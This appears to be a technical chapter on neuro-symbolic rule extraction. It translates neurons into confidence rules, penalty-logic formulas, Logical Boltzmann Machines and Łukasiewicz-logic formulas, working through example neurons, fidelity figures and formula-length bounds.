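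The other experiment replaced entire deep belief networks with rules. A deep belief network is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines in which each machine learns from the hidden layer of the one below. Tran and d'Avila Garcez trained 155 of these networks on MNIST, with hidden layers of 500 and 1,000 neurons, and extracted rules from every layer. They rescaled the values computed by each layer's rules and used them as inputs to the next layer's rules. For the top layer they used a separate rule for each pair of hidden neuron and digit, because a more compact version lost more. Even so, the average loss of accuracy was 15.3%, with a standard deviation of 5.9. If these are percentage points, the rules disagreed with their networks on at least 15.3% of the images on average, which means a fidelity of at most 84.7%.

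The near-perfect score in the first experiment does not contradict this, because the support vector machine was trained on the rules' own values. P's rule gives A alone and B alone the same value, but some others among the 500 rules probably give them different values, and a newly trained classifier can use those differences. In the second experiment, nothing is retrained. Each layer's weights were fitted to the activations of the layer below, and the rules supply different values. Suppose a neuron in the next layer switches on when its input from h exceeds 1.5. A alone should supply 2 and switch it on, but the rule supplies only 1.25. The next layer's rules then add their own errors. Tran and d'Avila Garcez also suggest that losses compound through the layers, and they give the graded pixel values as another possible cause. They report high fidelity on the promoter data, where all inputs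 are true or false.

They reduced the average accuracy gap between the network and its rules on MNIST to 9.3% by using the rules during training. After each pass through the training images, they extracted rules and measured the rules' error on a separate set of images. Whenever this error rose, they lowered the network's learning rate. This selects networks that suit the rules, and the average gap alone does not show whether the rules became more accurate or the networks less accurate.

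The rules can also go back into a network. A rule with confidence c becomes a hidden neuron with a weight of c for each positive literal and −c for each negated one, so P would return with weights of 1.25, 1.25, 1.25 and −1.25. Tran and d'Avila Garcez extracted rules from a network trained on 1,000 digits, inserted them into a new network, added further neurons and trained it on another 19,000 digits. The new network reached a slightly higher accuracy than one trained from scratch on all 20,000, and did so sooner. The inserted weights stay fixed in this method, so the added neurons have to learn whatever was lost in extracting the rules.

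### Penalty logic

A confidence rule approximates the weights of one neuron. Penalty logic, which Pinkas set out in a 1995 paper, instead represents the energy of a whole symmetric network exactly. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022), in *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, explain it with two formulas:

- c₁ : A ∨ B
- c₂ : ¬B

The number in front of a formula is the penalty for violating it. The penalty of a truth assignment is the sum of the penalties for the formulas it violates, and the preferred assignments are those with the lowest total.

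| A | B | A ∨ B | ¬B | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | violated | holds | c₁ |
| false | true | holds | violated | c₂ |
| true | false | holds | holds | 0 |
| true | true | holds | violated | c₂ |

The preferred assignment is A true and B false, whatever the two penalties are. The penalties matter once the formulas conflict. If we add c₃ : ¬A, no assignment satisfies all three formulas, and classical logic can draw no useful conclusion from them. In penalty logic, the four assignments now have total penalties of c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₂ + c₃, in the order of the table. The preferred assignment violates only the formula with the lowest penalty. With penalties of 3, 2 and 1, for example, A is still true and B false, at a total penalty of 1.

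**From formulas to a network.** To turn the two original formulas into an energy function, we write each as an expression that is 1 when the formula is violated and 0 when it holds. For A ∨ B this is (1 − A)(1 − B), and for ¬B it is B. Multiplying by the costs and adding gives the penalty:

c₁(1 − A)(1 − B) + c₂B = c₁ − c₁A + (c₂ − c₁)B + c₁AB

Apart from the constant c₁, this is the energy of a Hopfield network with two neurons. The weight between them is −c₁, the bias of A is c₁ and the bias of B is c₁ − c₂.

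**From a network to formulas.** Every weight and bias of a Hopfield network becomes one formula:

| In the network | Formula |
|---|---|
| Weight w > 0 between X and Y | w : X ∧ Y |
| Weight −w < 0 between X and Y | w : ¬(X ∧ Y) |
| Bias b > 0 of X | b : X |
| Bias −b < 0 of X | b : ¬X |

With c₁ = 3 and c₂ = 2, the network above has a weight of −3 and biases of 3 and 1. Translating it back into formulas gives 3 : ¬(A ∧ B), 3 : A and 1 : B, which differ from the original formulas. The penalties of the four assignments each rise by 1, from 3, 2, 0 and 2 to 4, 3, 1 and 3. The translation thus preserves the order of the assignments and the gaps between their penalties, but not the original formulas or the absolute values of the penalties. Reading the extracted formulas as separate beliefs of the network could be misleading, because a quite different list can describe the same energy.

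### P and Q with penalties

If P is the hidden neuron h, the same table turns its weights and bias into five formulas:

- 2 : h ∧ A
- 1 : h ∧ B
- 1 : h ∧ C
- 1 : ¬(h ∧ D)
- 1 : ¬h

The formulas keep A's double weight as a double penalty. When h is off, the assignment violates the first three formulas and has a total penalty of 4. When h is on, the total is 4 minus P's sum. Switching h on therefore lowers the penalty whenever the sum is positive, by the value of the sum. Q works the same way, with penalties of 2.3, 0.9, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.6.

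| True inputs | P: penalty with h off | P: penalty with h on | Saving in P | Saving in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| A, B and D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and D | 4 | 4 | 0 | −0.4 |

In the first three rows, both neurons come on, but the savings differ. In the last row, P's penalties are tied, so penalty logic does not determine whether h is on, although P outputs 0. Such a tie occurs on the four of the sixteen inputs where P's sum is exactly 0.

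In a restricted Boltzmann machine at a temperature of 1, a saving of g turns h on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)). With A, B and D true, this probability is 0.73 for P and 0.62 for Q. Multiplying all penalties by 10 would leave the order of the assignments unchanged but raise both probabilities above 0.99. The order is enough to find the preferred assignments, but the behaviour of a random network also depends on the gaps between the assignments' penalties.

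### When the network reaches the cheapest assignment

The match between energy and penalty does not guarantee that a running network will find the lowest value. Odense and d'Avila Garcez therefore say that a Hopfield network encodes a set of penalty-logic formulas if it always converges to a global minimum of its energy, a state with the lowest energy of all.

Many Hopfield networks can settle in an assignment that does not have the lowest penalty. Consider the formulas 2 : A ↔ B and 1 : A. Both hold when A and B are true, so the penalty is 0. When both are false, the penalty is 1. Switching on A alone would raise it to 2, and switching on B alone would raise it to 3. A network that starts with both neurons off and changes one at a time therefore stays there, in a local minimum. Someone who looked only at where the network settles would conclude that "both false" is as good an answer as "both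 true", although its penalty is higher.

A Boltzmann machine can leave a local minimum because its neurons sometimes switch in a way that raises the energy. If it runs long enough, it visits each state in proportion to its probability, and at a low temperature it spends most of its time in the lowest-energy states. But reaching those states may take a very long time.

### Logical Boltzmann Machines

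Pinkas's translation is simple when each formula involves at most two variables. A formula with three variables can produce a product such as xyz, but a connection joins only two neurons. The network then needs either connections among three or more neurons or additional hidden neurons, which may have to connect to one another. A restricted Boltzmann machine allows neither kind of connection. *Logical Boltzmann Machines* (Tran and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) avoids the problem by first rewriting the formula as a list of conjunctions, at most one of which can be true at a time.

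P's four Boolean rules do not have this form, since A ∧ B and A ∧ C can both be true. The paths that end in "true" in P's decision diagram do, because every input follows only one path. There are four, and each gets a hidden neuron:

| Conjunction | Weighted sum of its hidden neuron |
|---|---|
| A ∧ B | A + B − 1.5 |
| A ∧ ¬B ∧ C | A − B + C − 1.5 |
| A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬D | A − B − C − D − 0.5 |
| ¬A ∧ B ∧ C ∧ ¬D | −A + B + C − D − 1.5 |

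A positive literal has a weight of 1 and a negated one has a weight of −1. The bias is ε minus the number of positive literals, where ε is any number between 0 and 1, here 0.5. If the conjunction is true, the weighted inputs and the bias add up to exactly ε, and switching the neuron on lowers the energy by ε. If it is false, they add up to at most ε − 1, which is negative, so switching the neuron on would raise the energy. So the lowest energy for a given input is −ε if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. Dividing this energy by −ε gives the truth value.

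This machine has the same energy for all eight inputs on which P fires. Its weights of 1 and −1 come from the Boolean rules, and the machine for Q would be identical. The construction represents the formula exactly, but it cannot recover connection strengths that an earlier extraction discarded.

To represent strengths, Tran and d'Avila Garcez multiply the weights and bias of each hidden neuron by the weight of its formula. They prove that for any set of weighted formulas there is a machine whose lowest energy, divided by −ε, is the total weight of the formulas that an assignment satisfies. Maximising this total is the same as minimising the penalty. Their example is a well-known puzzle about conflicting defaults:

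- 1000 : Nixon → Republican
- 1000 : Nixon → Quaker
- 10 : Republican → ¬pacifist
- 10 : Quaker → pacifist

The machine needs seven hidden neurons. If the person is Nixon, the heavy weights make him both a Republican and a Quaker. Calling him a pacifist then violates one light rule, and calling him a non-pacifist violates the other. The satisfied weights add up to 2,010 either way, so the two answers tie. If the Quaker rule had a weight of 11, the answer would be that he is a pacifist, even though the rules would look the same without their weights.

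### How well the search works

*Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) gives a fuller account of these machines, including a shortcut for formulas that already consist of clauses (literals joined by "or") that must all hold. The method rewrites each clause separately. For example, A ∨ B ∨ C becomes A, or ¬A ∧ B, or ¬A ∧ ¬B ∧ C. The lowest energy for an assignment then corresponds to the number of clauses it satisfies, and an assignment that satisfies all of them has the lowest energy of all.

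Both publications report the same test of the search, on formulas that require M variables and at least one of N others to be true. With M = 20 and N = 10, 1,023 of about a billion possible assignments satisfy the formula. Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws the hidden neurons given the visible ones and vice versa, found all of them after about 7.5 million samples. Every accepted assignment was guaranteed to be correct, because the acceptance test used a limit on a smoothed version of the energy that no false assignment could reach. The formulas are also easy, because a person can read off the solutions at once.

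Random satisfiability problems, which require an assignment that satisfies many overlapping clauses, were much harder. Tran and colleagues report that Gibbs sampling solved problems with fewer than 40 variables but often got stuck in local minima on larger ones. Gradient-based methods tended to get stuck beyond 20 variables. General-purpose random optimisers handled up to 100, still far fewer than conventional solvers can. The energy function in these experiments was correct by construction, so the failures came from the search. The convergence condition is therefore a practical limit even for networks of modest size.

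### Strengths after training

A Logical Boltzmann Machine built from formulas can also learn from examples. Tran and d'Avila Garcez compared it with an ordinary restricted Boltzmann machine and two logic-based learning systems on seven data sets, including chess endgames and the properties of drug molecules. The Logical Boltzmann Machine had the highest accuracy on five. Its lead over the ordinary machine was below one percentage point on three of these five, and at most 3.3 points (71.84% against 68.54%, on one of the Alzheimer's drug tasks).

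Training changes the weights, however, and a hidden neuron stands for a single weighted conjunction only while its weights all have the same size. Once they differ, one can still describe the neuron exactly with the pairwise formulas of penalty logic, but these mention h, which may mean nothing to a reader. Formulas about the inputs alone have to reproduce how far the neuron lowers the energy for each input. For P this is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and three formulas with a weight of 1 each are enough:

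- 1 : (A ∧ ¬D) ∨ (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C) ∨ (B ∧ C ∧ ¬D)
- 1 : (A ∧ B ∧ ¬D) ∨ (A ∧ C ∧ ¬D) ∨ (A ∧ B ∧ C)
- 1 : A ∧ B ∧ C ∧ ¬D

The first formula consists of the four Boolean rules and holds when P's sum is at least 1. The second holds when the sum is at least 2, and the third when it is at least 3. When A and B are true and the other inputs are false, the first two formulas hold, and their weights add up to P's sum of 2. Q's less regular weights produce seven different positive sums, from 0.5 to 2.8, so the same method needs seven formulas. For a neuron with many inputs and arbitrary weights, almost every input combination on which it fires could need its own formula.

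## Reading a neuron as a formula of Łukasiewicz logic

Penalty logic keeps every weight of neuron P but requires each input to be either true or false. Łukasiewicz logic is a fuzzy logic, so a proposition can have any degree of truth between 0 and 1. One of its formulas computes exactly the number that P outputs, for both graded and true-or-false inputs. The formula contains no numbers and represents the weight of 2 on A only through the way it repeats A.

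### Connectives that are neurons

The logic has three basic connectives:

- ¬x = 1 − x ("not")
- x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y) ("or")
- x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1) ("and")

If x is 0.6 and y is 0.7, then ¬x is 0.4, x ⊕ y is 1 (the sum is 1.3, which is cut off at 1) and x ⊙ y is 0.3. When x and y are each either 0 or 1, the three connectives are the ordinary "not", "or" and "and".

The Łukasiewicz connectives ⊕ ("or") and ⊙ ("and") differ from their Boolean counterparts when a proposition occurs twice. In Boolean logic, "A or A" means the same as "A", but here 0.3 ⊕ 0.3 is 0.6. Similarly, 0.6 ⊙ 0.6 is 0.2. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) point out in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* that adding the law x ⊕ x = x would bring back Boolean logic, because min(1, 2x) equals x only if x is 0 or 1. Without that law, repeating a proposition can express the strength of a connection.

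Each connective is also a small neuron. If σ is the truncated identity, ¬x is σ(1 − x), x ⊕ y is σ(x + y) and x ⊙ y is σ(x + y − 1). *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* credits Castro and Trillas with establishing the link between such neurons and connectives, and Leandro with extending it. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction Using Łukasiewicz Logics*, Leandro (2016) lists the eight two-input neurons with weights of 1 or −1 that act as an "and" or an "or". Six are shown here, and the other two swap x and y.

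| Formula | Neuron | Output at x = 0.6, y = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| x ⊕ y | σ(x + y) | 1 |
| x ⊙ y | σ(x + y − 1) | 0.3 |
| x ⊕ ¬y | σ(x − y + 1) | 0.9 |
| x ⊙ ¬y | σ(x − y) | 0 |
| ¬x ⊕ ¬y | σ(−x − y + 2) | 0.7 |
| ¬x ⊙ ¬y | σ(−x − y + 1) | 0 |

The weights determine which inputs are negated, and the bias determines whether the connective is "and" or "or". For any number of inputs, a neuron with p weights of 1 and n weights of −1 is the conjunction of its literals if its bias is 1 − p, and their disjunction if its bias is n. Since every connective is a neuron, one can also turn a formula into a network by connecting the neurons for its connectives.

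With three or more inputs, some biases fall between those that give a conjunction and those that give a disjunction, as in σ(−x + y + z). Leandro calls such neurons un-representable and approximates them. Each of his three candidate formulas for this neuron is wrong on one of the eight combinations of true/false inputs. But an exact formula exists if inputs may occur more than once.

### McNaughton's theorem

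McNaughton proved in 1951 which functions the formulas of this logic can compute. A function that takes n inputs between 0 and 1 to an output between 0 and 1 has a formula if and only if it is continuous and made up of finitely many linear pieces, each with integer coefficients.

The connectives of Łukasiewicz logic are continuous, so a tiny change in their inputs makes only a tiny change in their output. No formula built from them can match a neuron with a step activation on graded inputs, because that neuron's output jumps at its threshold.

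The second condition requires the function to be piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of flat pieces joined at edges. P has three pieces: 0, 2A + B + C − D − 1, and 1. Functions such as x² and the product of two inputs fail this condition because they have no flat pieces.

The coefficients must be integers because a formula starts from single inputs, and the connectives can only add them, subtract them, bring in the constant 1 and cut off the result at 0 or 1. No formula can compute x/2, for example, because x/2 is 0.5 when x is 1, while the connectives turn zeros and ones only into zeros and ones. For the same reason, no formula of plain Łukasiewicz logic can compute neuron Q, which outputs 0.7 when only A is true.

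Every function from true/false inputs to a true/false output has a formula in Boolean logic. Only some functions on graded inputs have a formula in Łukasiewicz logic, but these include every function that a neuron can compute with integer weights and the truncated identity as its activation function.

The theorem guarantees that a formula exists but doesn't show how to read it off a network. *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2024) gives an algorithm that does this for ReLU networks of any depth with integer weights, as long as the inputs and the final output lie between 0 and 1.

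### The algorithm

The algorithm first replaces each ReLU neuron with neurons that use the truncated identity. A ReLU neuron can output more than 1, which no degree of truth can. But its inputs are bounded, so its sum has a maximum, and several truncated neurons can share the output between them. If P had a ReLU activation, its sum s could be as high as 2 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3, and three neurons would replace it:

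max(0, s) = σ(s) + σ(s − 1) + σ(s − 2)

At s = 2.4, the three outputs are 1, 1 and 0.4. The new neurons have the same input and outgoing weights as the old one, and their biases differ by 1 from one neuron to the next.

Next, the algorithm turns each truncated neuron into a formula by removing one unit of weight at a time. Let f be the neuron's sum, x an input with a positive weight, and f₀ the same sum with that weight reduced by 1, so that f = f₀ + x. Then

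σ(f) = (σ(f₀) ⊕ x) ⊙ σ(f₀ + 1)

The last factor, σ(f₀ + 1), is needed when f₀ is negative. In that case σ(f₀) is 0, however far f₀ is below zero. For example, if f₀ is −0.3 and x is 0.8, the correct output is 0.5, but σ(f₀) ⊕ x is 0.8. The last factor is 0.7, and 0.8 ⊙ 0.7 is 0.5.

The proof checks four cases:

- If f₀ is 1 or more, both sides are 1.
- If f₀ is −1 or less, both sides are 0.
- If f₀ is above −1 but not above 0, then σ(f₀) is 0, and the right side is x ⊙ (f₀ + 1) = max(0, x + f₀), which is σ(f).
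- If f₀ is between 0 and 1, the last factor is 1, and the right side is f₀ ⊕ x = min(1, f₀ + x), which is again σ(f).

For a negative weight, the algorithm uses σ(f) = ¬σ(1 − f), which reverses all the signs. A branch ends when its sum can no longer exceed 0 or can no longer fall below 1, because the neuron is then constant.

Finally, the algorithm combines the neurons' formulas by replacing each input from the layer below, in each formula, with that input's own formula.

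### Neuron P in full

P already has a truncated identity, so the work starts with the second step. Removing one unit of A gives

P = (σ(A + B + C − D − 1) ⊕ A) ⊙ σ(A + B + C − D)

Both remaining neurons still contain A with a weight of 1. Removing it from each gives

σ(A + B + C − D − 1) = (σ(B + C − D − 1) ⊕ A) ⊙ σ(B + C − D)

σ(A + B + C − D) = (σ(B + C − D) ⊕ A) ⊙ σ(B + C − D + 1)

Only three different neurons without A are left. Two of them follow directly from the rule about biases, and the one in the middle needs one more removal, this time of B:

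- T₃ = σ(B + C − D − 1) = B ⊙ C ⊙ ¬D
- T₂ = σ(B + C − D) = ((C ⊙ ¬D) ⊕ B) ⊙ (C ⊕ ¬D)
- T₁ = σ(B + C − D + 1) = B ⊕ C ⊕ ¬D

On true/false inputs, T₃ is true if all three of B, C and ¬D hold, T₂ if at least two do, and T₁ if at least one does. T₂ is Leandro's un-representable neuron with different letters, here with an exact formula in which C and D occur twice. Putting everything together gives

P = (((T₃ ⊕ A) ⊙ T₂) ⊕ A) ⊙ ((T₂ ⊕ A) ⊙ T₁)

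The table checks the formula at two inputs where C and D are 0. U and V are the two neurons left after the first removal.

| Part | A = B = 0.6 | A = 0.5, B = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| T₃ | 0 | 0 |
| T₂ | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| T₁ | 1 | 1 |
| U = (T₃ ⊕ A) ⊙ T₂ | 0.2 | 0 |
| V = (T₂ ⊕ A) ⊙ T₁ | 1 | 0.8 |
| P = (U ⊕ A) ⊙ V | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Both results match P's outputs.

### What happens to the weight of 2

The effect of the weight of 2 on A is easiest to see when C and D are false. If B is also false, T₃ and T₂ are 0 and T₁ is 1, so the formula reduces to A ⊙ A, which is the neuron σ(2A − 1). If B is true, T₂ and T₁ are 1, so it reduces to A ⊕ A, which is σ(2A). When A is 0.6, the output is 0.2 if B is false and 1 if B is true. With a weight of 1 on A, these outputs would be 0 and 0.6.

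On true/false inputs, the repetition has no effect. A ⊕ A and A ⊙ A are then both just A, and P's formula shrinks to

T₃ ∨ (A ∧ T₁)

This is true if B, C and ¬D all hold, or if A holds with at least one of them. It expands to the four Boolean rules that P shares with Q, so the formula contains everything SUBSET found as well as the graded outputs.

The reverse does not work. Replacing "and" and "or" in the four rules with ⊙ and ⊕ gives

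(A ⊙ B) ⊕ (A ⊙ C) ⊕ (A ⊙ ¬D) ⊕ (B ⊙ C ⊙ ¬D)

This happens to give the correct 0.8 at A = B = 0.6 and C = D = 0, but at A = 0.5 and B = 0.3 it gives 0.5 instead of 0.3. A fuzzy reading of the Boolean rules can't recover the correct graded outputs in general, because the rules don't contain the information needed to compute them.

A reader also can't find A's weight by counting how often A occurs in the formula. Written out in full, P's formula has 19 variable occurrences: three of A, four of B, and six each of C and D. A has the largest weight but occurs least often, because the algorithm removed it first. If the algorithm instead removes B, C and D first and A last, the formula still has 19 occurrences, but 12 are of A and only one is of B. Zhang and Bölcskei note that the order affects only the formula's form, not the function it computes. To recover A's weight of 2, a reader has to evaluate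 the formula at two nearby values of A and compare the results.

The extraction is quantitative by the definition used here, because the formula computes the strength of the output as a degree of truth. It is unusual, though, because the formula's structure encodes all the connection strengths, with no number attached to any part of it.

### Passing degrees from layer to layer

Łukasiewicz formulas avoid the rounding errors of chained Boolean rules. Suppose another neuron receives P and a further input E, and computes σ(2P + E − 1). With x for P, its formula is

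((x ⊙ E) ⊕ x) ⊙ (x ⊕ E)

If P is 0.8 and E is 0.1, the neuron outputs 0.7. In the formula, x ⊙ E is 0, so the first bracket is 0.8. The second bracket, x ⊕ E, is 0.9, so the result is 0.8 ⊙ 0.9 = 0.7. The degree of 0.8 goes into the next formula unrounded, so fidelity is 100% at every point of the input range, not only on a sample of test cases, whatever the cutoff.

The drawback is that the combined formula is longer. The new formula contains x three times, and each x stands for P's 19 variable occurrences, so the combined formula has 3 × 19 + 2 = 59 of them.

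### Weights that are not whole numbers

Training normally produces weights like Q's, not P's. One response is to push the weights towards integers during training, and another is to extend the logic.

Gerla added division operators δₙ, where δₙx is x/n, to Łukasiewicz logic to get Rational Łukasiewicz logic. Its formulas compute exactly the functions that McNaughton's theorem describes, except that the coefficients may be fractions. Amato, Di Nola and Gerla showed that networks with rational weights and the truncated identity as activation function compute functions of this logic.

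To extract a formula, Zhang and Bölcskei turn the fractions back into integers. For Q, this again means multiplying by 10, and ten neurons with integer weights then replace it:

hᵢ = σ(23A + 9B + 12C − 11D − 16 − i), for i = 0, 1, …, 9

Q is the sum of the outputs of h₀ to h₉ divided by 10, or δ₁₀h₀ ⊕ δ₁₀h₁ ⊕ … ⊕ δ₁₀h₉. At A = B = 0.6 and C = D = 0, the sum inside h₀ is 3.2, so the first three neurons each output 1, the fourth outputs 0.2 and the rest output 0. These add up to 3.2, so Q outputs 0.32.

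For arbitrary real weights, Di Nola, Gerla and Leuştean used a logic that can multiply a degree of truth by any real number from 0 to 1. In this logic, the algorithm can remove any amount up to 1 in a single step. Removing one unit of A from Q gives

Q = (σ(1.3A + 0.9B + 1.2C − 1.1D − 1.6) ⊕ A) ⊙ σ(1.3A + 0.9B + 1.2C − 1.1D − 0.6)

At the same input, the first neuron outputs 0 and the last outputs 0.72, and 0.6 ⊙ 0.72 is again 0.32. A second step removes another unit of A, and a third removes the remaining 0.3 by putting "0.3 times A" into the formula, so part of the weight appears as an explicit number. A more expressive logic needs less repetition to represent the weights.

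Computers store weights with a limited number of digits, so the rational logic can in principle describe every stored network. But the common denominator of thousands of trained weights is enormous, and the number of integer neurons grows with it.

### How long the formulas get

Let m be the sum of the absolute values of a neuron's weights. Each removal replaces one neuron with two, each with a sum one smaller, and adds one occurrence of the removed input to the formula. Zhang and Bölcskei conclude that the formula has at most 2ᵐ − 1 variable occurrences. For P, m is 5 and the bound is 31.

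The same recursion gives the exact length. When the sum is written with only positive weights, as in 2A + B + C + ¬D − 2 for P, m is the total of the weights and t is the number subtracted at the end. If the neuron isn't constant, the length is one less than the number of ways to choose t + 1 things out of m + 1. For P this is (6 choose 3) − 1 = 19. Both orders of removal gave this total because the length depends only on m and t.

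Although Q is hardly more complicated than P, its formulas in the rational logic are extremely long. Each of the ten integer neurons has an m of 23 + 9 + 12 + 11 = 55, so the bound on the length of its formula is about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ occurrences. The exact length for h₀ is (56 choose 28) − 1, or about 7.6 × 10¹⁵. In the logic with real coefficients, eight removals are enough for Q (three for A, one for B, and two each for C and D), and the same counting argument gives a bound of 2⁸ − 1 = 255 occurrences.

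Most of a long formula is repetition. Even P's formula contains T₂ twice. For h₀, removing the units in a fixed order produces at most 784 different non-constant neurons, so if we could name each part and reuse the name, we would need at most 784 short definitions. Decision diagrams save space in the same way.

### Why depth can shorten formulas

Zhang and Bölcskei compared formulas for the same function obtained in different ways. Their main example starts with the hat function g, which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. It has a short formula:

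g(x) = (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x)

At x = 0.3, x ⊕ x is 0.6 and x ⊙ x is 0, so g is 0.6. At x = 0.7, x ⊕ x is 1 and x ⊙ x is 0.4, so g is again 0.6. Applying g twice gives a function with two teeth, and applying it three times gives one with four. In general, s applications give a sawtooth with 2ˢ straight pieces and slopes of 2ˢ and −2ˢ.

Two older methods start from the function rather than from a network that computes it. The Schauder hat method builds the function out of small pyramid-shaped functions and joins their formulas with ⊕. The hyperplane method truncates each linear piece of the function, finds a formula for it, and combines the formulas using minimum and maximum, which can also be written with the three connectives. Zhang and Bölcskei compared both methods with their own algorithm, which they ran on a deep network (s copies of the network for g, one after another) and on a shallow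 network with one hidden layer.

| Method | Length of the sawtooth's formula | s = 3 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, deep network | exactly 4ˢ | 64 | 1,024 |
| Schauder hat | at least on the order of 2^(s+1) | 16 | 64 |
| Hyperplane | at least on the order of 8ˢ | 512 | 32,768 |
| Algorithm, shallow network | on the order of 2^(2^(s+1)) | 65,536 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Only the first row gives actual lengths. The other rows leave out constant factors and show only how fast the lengths grow. Zhang and Bölcskei write that the deep network provably gives formulas about as long as those from the two older methods, or shorter. For the Schauder hat method, their lower bound is too weak to prove this, since 2^(s+1) is smaller than 4ˢ once s exceeds 1. Their simulations do support the claim, because the Schauder hat formulas grew much faster than the bound and were significantly longer than those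 from the deep network.

The gap between the deep and the shallow network comes from the size of the weights. Depth helps whenever it replaces one large weight with a sequence of small ones, because the length of one neuron's formula can grow exponentially with its total weight. The deep network produces steep slopes by doubling the slope at each layer, and none of its neurons has a total weight above 2. Substitution multiplies the formula's length by 4 per layer. The shallow network has to produce a slope of 2ˢ in one step, so each of its hidden neurons has a weight of 2ˢ, which is 32 for s = 5.

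The sawtooth suits a deep network unusually well because it consists of one function applied repeatedly. Zhang and Bölcskei therefore also generated random formulas with 4 to 14 variable occurrences, 500 for each length, and turned each formula into a deep network and a shallow one. The algorithm recovered formulas from the deep networks that were almost exactly as long as the originals. The other methods gave longer ones. The result also held for formulas with three variables, which the comparison's implementations of the two older methods could not handle.

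Zhang and Bölcskei infer that the algorithm can reveal logical structure in the data on which a network was trained. The experiment doesn't test this, because its deep networks were translated from formulas, connective by connective, rather than trained, so they already contained the logical structure. A trained network may compute the same function with layers that match no short formula.

### Smaller formulas with extra variables

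The first step of the algorithm can also greatly increase the number of neurons. A ReLU neuron whose output can reach a million needs about a million truncated neurons, although its weights take only a few digits to write down. Preto and Finger (2026) point out this problem in *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks* and describe a construction that avoids it. The size of the result grows only polynomially with the length of the network's description. The construction also handles fractions without adding operators to Łukasiewicz logic.

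They replace each ReLU neuron with a single truncated one by rescaling. If P had a ReLU activation, its largest output would be 3. Dividing its weights and bias by 3 keeps the output between 0 and 1, and multiplying the next layer's weights on P by 3 cancels the change. The network keeps the same number of neurons, but its weights usually become fractions.

To express fractions, Preto and Finger add variables and fix their values with side conditions that must be completely true. The condition Z ⊕ Z ⊕ Z ↔ X, where ↔ means "has the same degree of truth as", makes Z a third of X when X is less than 1. If X is 1, any Z of at least 1/3 satisfies the condition, so a second condition requires Z to be no greater than 1/3. To define the constant 1/3, they add a variable Y that must have the same degree of truth as ¬(Y ⊕ Y). Its value y then satisfies y = 1 − 2y, so y is 1/3.

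Extra variables also shorten formulas that repeat a term. To use X 23 times, one can define X₂ as X ⊕ X, X₄ as X₂ ⊕ X₂, and so on up to X₁₆, then write X ⊕ X₂ ⊕ X₄ ⊕ X₁₆. Further variables stand for the output of each neuron, so the formulas in the next layer can use those variables instead of copying whole formulas.

An earlier method by Preto and Finger started from the function that the network computes. It went through every combination of hidden neurons being on or off, with three cases for the output neuron, and found the network's linear expression in each. A network with 20 hidden neurons and one output has 3 × 2²⁰, or about 3.1 million, combinations. Preto and Finger report that the new construction performed substantially better on randomly generated networks than both this method and an adapted version of Zhang and Bölcskei's.

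The result is less like a rule than P's formula is, because its conclusion is a single variable whose value can be found only by solving all the side conditions together. Preto and Finger concede that people can't necessarily interpret large formulas, and they see formal verification as a more immediate use. Verification requires an exact and compact formula, but people don't have to be able to read it. For example, a program could prove that no small change to an input alters the network's answer.

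### Where the correspondence stops

Degrees of truth lie between 0 and 1, so most inputs have to be rescaled first, which changes their weights. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.05 on a temperature T between −20 and 40 degrees Celsius. With x = (T + 20)/60, the term 0.05T becomes 3x − 1. The weight is now 3, which the neuron's formula can express by repeating x. If T were in Fahrenheit, the original weight would be different, but x would be the same, and so would the formula. The number of repetitions therefore reflects the effect of the input's whole range, not the effect of one degree.

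The neurons' outputs may also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen, 2026) allows arbitrary real values throughout a ReLU network with rational weights and translates the network into Rational Pavelka logic, which adds a constant to Łukasiewicz logic for every rational degree of truth. Since a formula can only take values from 0 to 1, the translation first maps the range from −k to k onto that range, where k is large enough for the network. The formula then gives a scaled version of the network's output. Heiman and colleagues see a natural connection between the logic's truth constants and a network's weights and biases.

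The activation function is a firmer limit. ReLU and the truncated identity are piecewise linear, and so is every network built from them. The logistic function and tanh have no straight segments, so no formula in any of these logics computes a logistic neuron exactly. A formula can describe only a piecewise linear approximation of the curve, and closer approximations need more pieces. The trained KBANN networks from which Towell and Shavlik extracted their rules had logistic neurons, so no formula would represent them exactly.

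## Training a network so that its weights become whole numbers

Neuron Q's formulas are extremely long because its weights are not small whole numbers. To address this, Leandro changes the training to push every weight towards −1, 0 or 1 while the network learns. He calls this crystallisation. A weight of 0 removes a connection, and the sign of any other weight shows whether the formula negates that input. In the best case, one can read the formula directly from the finished network.

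### What a crystallised neuron computes

A neuron whose weights are all 1 or −1 is a conjunction at one bias and a disjunction at another. The whole numbers between these two biases also give neurons whose output varies, but these fit neither case. With two inputs there is nothing in between. With three inputs there is one such bias, as in σ(−x + y + z + b):

| Bias b | True on true/false inputs if | Formula |
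|---|---|---|
| −1 | all of ¬x, y and z hold | ¬x ⊙ y ⊙ z |
| 0 | at least two of them hold | neither a conjunction nor a disjunction |
| 1 | at least one of them holds | ¬x ⊕ y ⊕ z |

The middle neuron is a 2-of-3 rule. In general, the neurons that Leandro calls un-representable are M-of-N rules with M between 2 and N − 1.

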